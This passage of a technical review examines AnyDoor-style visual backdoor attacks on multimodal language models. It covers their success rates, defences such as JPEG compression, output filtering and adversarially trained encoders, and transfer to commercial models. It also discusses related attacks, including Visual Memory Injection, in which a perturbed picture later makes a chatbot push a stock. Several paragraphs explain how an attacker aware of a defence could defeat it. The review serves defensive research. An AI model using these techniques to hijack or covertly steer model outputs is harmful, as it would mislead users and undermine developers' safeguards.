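The claim rests mainly on the pixel attack. The 11.5-point gap there is larger than chance variation in the test pairs would normally produce, but success on the 7B model jumped from 56.5% to 75.5% when the perturbation limit rose from 48/255 to 56/255. One run per model is not enough to confirm the difference. Under the border attack, which is more effective, both models gave the target string equally often, and the larger model's ordinary answers changed more. Both models use the same image encoder and differ mainly in the size of the language model, so these results give little reason to think that a bigger language model protects against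 the attack.

The remaining three models needed different settings. InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 answer VQAv2 questions in a few words, so Lu and colleagues gave them a shorter target string in the style of an error code and could use ExactMatch for the ordinary answers too. For MiniGPT-4, which writes longer answers, they kept the default target but used corner patches instead of a border.

| Model | Placement | Success with trigger | Ordinary answers |
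|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | Border, 6 pixels | 70.5% | 73.0% unchanged |
| BLIP-2 | Border, 6 pixels | 42.5% | 60.5% unchanged |
| MiniGPT-4 | Corner, 40-pixel patches | 43.0% | BLEU@4 of 12.5 |

The attack was much less successful here than on LLaVA-1.5, even though a shorter target should be easier to produce and a 6-pixel border covers a larger share of the smaller images that InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 take. Lu and colleagues seem to have developed their settings on LLaVA-1.5, so better settings may exist for the other models. The rates show that the attack can work on several architectures, but the targets and placements differ too much to rank the four models by vulnerability.

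Lu and colleagues' most informative figures on benign behaviour are those for ordinary answers. When an answer is only a word or two long, changing it often changes its meaning. The pattern changed 27% of InstructBLIP's answers and 39.5% of BLIP-2's. Some of the new answers may be synonyms and others may correct a mistake, but a user who knew the model well would probably notice the difference. MiniGPT-4's score of 12.5 means that its answers shared little wording with the clean ones. The attack made limited progress towards either of its aims on that model.

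Lu and colleagues also applied a border to randomly chosen frames of a video, to imitate a robot whose view keeps changing. They show examples in which the model answers normally without the trigger and gives the target string with it, but they report no success rate. The model receives each frame as a separate picture, so the task resembles the tests on photographs. It doesn't include the blur and changes of light that a sticker on a moving camera would add.

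## Defences, transfer to other models and later attacks

A defender can't find AnyDoor's backdoor in the training data or the weights, so they have to check the input images, check the model's answers, or make the model generally less sensitive to small changes in pixels.

### Altering images before the model receives them

Lu and colleagues tested whether ordinary changes to an image would stop the 6-pixel border from working. They either cropped, resized and rescaled the images or added Gaussian noise, a small random change to every pixel value.

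| Dataset | Success, unaltered | Success, cropped and resized | Success, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 89.5% | 90.5% | 74.0% |
| SVIT | 95.0% | 90.5% | 85.5% |
| DALL-E | 95.5% | 95.5% | 45.5% |

Cropping and resizing did little to weaken the attack. (The SVIT and VQAv2 results are identical, including a BLEU@4 score of 38.7, so one may be a copying error.) The crop was presumably mild, because cutting six pixels from each side of a 336-pixel image would remove the whole perturbed border and only 7% of the picture. An attacker who expected such a crop could use a wider border or perturb the whole image.

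Adding noise weakened the attack more. Lu and colleagues call the decline on VQAv2 and SVIT "marginal", but the 15.5-point drop on VQAv2 is far larger than the choice of 200 test pairs would explain. On the DALL-E set, success fell by more than half, which they attribute to synthetic images being more sensitive to noise. BLEU@4 on that set rose from 46.6 to 56.3, so the ordinary answers also moved closer to the clean ones, which is consistent with the noise partly disabling the pattern. However, a backdoor that works 45.5% of the time is still useful to an attacker who can repeat the query.

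Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024) reproduced AnyDoor and tried other defences against it in *SoK*, their survey of attacks on multimodal models. They attacked the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the DALL-E set, using the default perturbation size for each placement.

| Placement | No defence | Fewer colour levels | Neural purifier | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 15% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
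| Border | 20% | 17.5% | 15% | 0% |
| Pixel | 96% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0% |

JPEG compression, the usual way to reduce the file size of photographs, stopped all three attacks and takes less than a hundredth of a second per image. It splits a picture into small blocks, breaks each block into wave patterns and rounds off their strengths, which discards fine detail that people hardly notice. The pixel attack seems to depend on this detail.

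Oddly, the undefended border attack succeeded only 20% of the time here, although the border was the most effective placement in the original experiments and succeeded on 89.5% of VQAv2 questions with the same 13-billion-parameter model. Sun and colleagues don't explain the difference in their appendix. The optimisation may have gone badly, which would fit the instability in the original results. The corner and border rows are weak evidence that JPEG compression works as a defence, because most of those attacks failed without it. The drop from 96% to 0% for the pixel attack is much stronger evidence.

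The drop to 0% does not settle whether JPEG is a good defence, because it has only been measured against an attacker who did not expect compression. Sun and colleagues reproduced the published attacks and then compressed the images. Elsewhere in the paper, they formulate the problem that an attacker who knows about the defence would solve, but they do not include such an attacker in their AnyDoor experiment. If *d* is the defence, this attacker would replace *A*(*V*) with *d*(*A*(*V*)) in both terms of AnyDoor's loss and look for a pattern that still works after compression. JPEG's rounding step gives no useful gradient, but the attacker can use a smooth approximation of it to compute one.

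JPEG compression was also less effective against another attack in the same paper, in which Sun and colleagues perturbed images to make MiniGPT-4 comply with harmful requests. Between 22.5% and 35% of the attempts still succeeded after compression.

Random changes to the image are harder for an attacker to prepare for than fixed ones. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that strong random transformations of the image raised a standard model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of specially hardened models. They assume the attacker knows the model's weights but not how the defender transforms the image. An attacker who knew about the transformations could average the gradient over many random versions of the image, much as AnyDoor averages over 20 altered copies.

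Sun and colleagues also filtered the output by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo whether each answer was unsafe. This cut the attack's success rate to 0% for every placement and added perhaps one to three seconds per query. But the default target string is easy to catch because it is an open threat. A string that recommended a particular phone would probably pass, since the filter looks for forbidden content such as hate speech, malware and fraud.

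### Adversarially trained encoders

Developers can also make the model less sensitive to perturbations. In adversarial training, they compute perturbations against a network as it learns and train it to answer correctly despite them. For MLLMs, they usually harden the image encoder. They can fine-tune CLIP on perturbed images while keeping its output close to the original, as in FARE, so that the new encoder fits into an existing model. They can also train an encoder on perturbed images at large scale and then build the MLLM around it, but this takes much more compute.

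In *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), targeted attacks succeeded every time on a LLaVA model with the original CLIP, while the models with large-scale robust encoders resisted them even at high perturbation limits. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) also tested targeted attacks and reported that a limit of 4/255 was too small to defeat any of the hardened models. At 16/255, a model that used adversarial training for both the encoder and the later instruction tuning did best.

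The large-scale robust encoders seem to be worth the extra computation. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues found that under strong untargeted attacks, these encoders raised accuracy on visual questions by an average of 11.7 percentage points over the plug-in ones. They also found that adversarial training of a whole MLLM made it worse on both clean and perturbed images when its encoder was ordinary CLIP, but helped when the encoder was already robust. Robust encoders did reduce performance on clean images, where the original CLIP still gave the best results.

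These results should carry over to AnyDoor's pixel attack at the same limits. A universal pattern is harder to find than a perturbation fitted to a single image, so an encoder that withstands fitted perturbations should also withstand universal ones. But AnyDoor's default limit is 32/255, and its border and corner attacks have no limit on how much a pixel may change. The encoders above were trained to resist small changes spread over the whole image, so they may not resist large changes in 7% of it, and the tests did not include the border attack.

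### Transfer to other models

An attacker without a model's weights has to compute the pattern on a different model and hope it transfers. This is usually the case with commercial models, whose developers keep the weights private.

In 2024 the prospects for transfer to other models looked poor. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied image jailbreaks, which are images that make a model comply with harmful requests, on over 40 open models. Each image worked on the models it was computed on, up to eight at once, but had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model.

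In these tests, images transferred only between closely related models. Schaeffer and colleagues built several models from identical starting points and gave some of them extra training data. An image computed on the basic version raised the others' scores for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the basic version. Images computed on eight near-copies of a model usually worked almost perfectly on it. They did not claim that transferable attacks don't exist.

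Attackers have since made images transfer to leading commercial models, but with an easier goal. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) start with two unrelated pictures. They change the first by at most 16/255 per pixel value, until the image encoders of five open models represent the two similarly. Then they ask a commercial model to describe the changed picture in at most 25 words. They count the attack as a success if GPT-4o judges that this description has the same subject as the model's description of the second picture.

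In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tried this on five recent models with 1,000 pairs of pictures each. The average success rate was 66.7%, ranging from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The best earlier method averaged 45.2%. A rival method in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reached 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. In a smaller test on six slightly older models, JPEG compression lowered the success rate of Jia and colleagues' attack only from 85.5% to 80.3%. Against a learned purifier, the most effective of the six defences they tested, the attack still succeeded 58.7% of the time.

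These attacks change what the model takes the picture to show. Encoders trained on similar photographs and captions probably represent a picture's content in fairly similar ways, which may be why the change transfers. AnyDoor's pattern has to do more, because it must make the model output exact words, and only when the question contains the trigger. Both effects depend heavily on the language model behind the encoder. Jia and colleagues used one fixed request throughout and did not try to implant a trigger or a set sentence.

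Jailbreaks fall in between, since the answer must be harmful but can use any wording. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), images computed on the open model Qwen-VL produced unsafe answers from GPT-4o 17.0% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29.6% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 34.8%. The images transferred better than the 2024 study would have suggested, although all three models were old by 2026.

### Disturbing an answer and dictating it

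Success rates in this field can therefore measure very different things. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) showed how much the rates can differ by scoring the same answers in two ways. They computed universal images for seven target phrases, such as an instruction to visit a website, and used a second network to turn each image into faint noise on ordinary photographs and screenshots. They compared 6,615 pairs of answers from four open models, with each pair containing one answer to the clean image and one to the perturbed image.

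The perturbation changed the wording of 66.4% of the answers by more than a set amount. But only 0.756% (50 answers) contained anything related to the target phrase, and only two contained the phrase itself. In one of those two, a model transcribing a screenshot of computer code wrote out the attacker's web address. The other 48 answers only mentioned related topics. For a scanned bill, for example, the answer mentioned account numbers and banks instead of the phrase "card number".

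Liu and Lao's attack was good at spoiling answers but very poor at choosing them, though their first number alone would have made it look very dangerous as a way to control a model's output. The poor control is partly due to their method, because the second network, which they used without retraining, tends to lose the exact wording of the target. Their 0.030% rate for verbatim injection is therefore not an estimate of what AnyDoor would achieve, since AnyDoor optimises the pattern directly for the target string. AnyDoor's high rates on LLaVA-1.5 are ExactMatch scores, which measure control over the output and not just disruption.

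### Visual Memory Injection

AnyDoor's trigger normally has to come from the attacker or an accomplice. Schlarmann and Hein, who cite AnyDoor, designed an attack in which an innocent user supplies the trigger. The attacker posts an attractive picture online with a perturbation of at most 8/255, a quarter of the default for AnyDoor's pixel attack. A user downloads the picture, asks a chatbot where it was taken, and moves on to other topics. The picture stays in the model's context, so if the user later asks which stock to buy, the model recommends GameStop.

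Like AnyDoor's, the loss has two terms, one rewarding a normal answer to the first question about the picture and the other rewarding the target string when the user raises the chosen topic. Schlarmann and Hein add a sample conversation between the first question and the chosen topic. They lengthen it by one exchange every five optimisation steps, up to eight turns, and then start again from the shortest. When they optimised without this conversation, the attack soon failed as the chat grew longer.

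Schlarmann and Hein tested the attack on Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, in conversations of up to 27 turns. The targets were a stock, a phone, a political party and a car that doesn't exist. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the recommendation when asked and had not mentioned it earlier. They plot success rates against conversation length. The attack sometimes succeeded for every combination of model and target, including in conversations that differed from those used in the optimisation. It generally succeeded less often on Qwen3-VL than on the older Qwen2.5-VL. Rewording the questions lowered success only slightly, so the trigger depends more on the topic of a question than on its exact wording.

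Each curve is based on only 20 pictures, so one picture changes a rate by five percentage points. A moderate rate may be enough for this attacker, who can test many pictures in private and post only those that work. AnyDoor's attacker has less choice, because one pattern must work on whatever the camera sees. Schlarmann and Hein fit each perturbation to one known picture, which is much easier and probably helps explain why their perturbations can be so small.

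The attack did worse on unfamiliar conversations about planning a holiday after 8,000 steps than after 2,000, apparently because it had overfitted. This is a reason to doubt that extra steps alone would fix AnyDoor's failure on its function-call target.

Pictures computed on Qwen3-VL worked about as well on two models that other developers had fine-tuned from it, one for Southeast Asian languages and one for medicine. This agrees with the 2024 finding that closely related models are the easiest targets. A company that builds a product on a public model may therefore inherit the weakness, even if it never releases its own weights. The attacker still needs the public model's weights, and Schlarmann and Hein leave open the problem of attacking models available only through an online interface.

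### ProAda, a conditional attack for privacy

*Answer It or Not?* (Bai, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar conditional loss for a benign purpose. Its method, ProAda, perturbs a photograph before the owner shares it. The trigger is any intrusive question, such as one about a person's age or the number on a credit card. A model should reply "Unknown" to such questions and answer others as usual.

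Bai and colleagues used BLIP-2 to fit a separate perturbation of at most 16/255 to each of 200 photographs. The model replied "Unknown" to 93.0% of the intrusive questions, and its answers to 92.4% of the general questions stayed very close in meaning to the originals. The optimisation did not use most of these questions. An earlier method that tries to block every question did as well on the intrusive ones (93.8%) but preserved only 43.1% of the general answers.

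This result also helps to interpret *VisInject*, where BLIP-2 was the only model whose answers never changed. Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2's narrow connection between encoder and language model may filter out perturbations, though they consider their own second network the most likely cause. BLIP-2 is evidently not immune to adversarial images in general, since Bai and colleagues controlled its answers at the same limit of 16/255 and AnyDoor's border had already succeeded on 42.5% of questions.

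ProAda holds up fairly well when someone alters the protected photograph:

| Change to the photograph | Intrusive questions refused | General answers preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| Rotation | 62.0% | 79.6% |
| Noise | 80.1% | 79.2% |

Rotation weakened the protection most. The figures for general answers may be lower partly because of the image changes themselves, since a model can answer differently about a rotated photograph even without a perturbation.

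Transfer was much worse. On InstructBLIP, a model derived from BLIP-2, the perturbed photographs changed 53.8% of the answers to intrusive questions but produced "Unknown" for only 9.6%. A different loss function raised the share of "Unknown" answers to 17.3%. A changed answer may protect someone's privacy if it is wrong, but it could also state the same fact in other words. Poor transfer is a more serious problem for ProAda than for an AnyDoor attacker who knows which model a robot runs, because people who post photographs can't choose which model a stranger will use on them.
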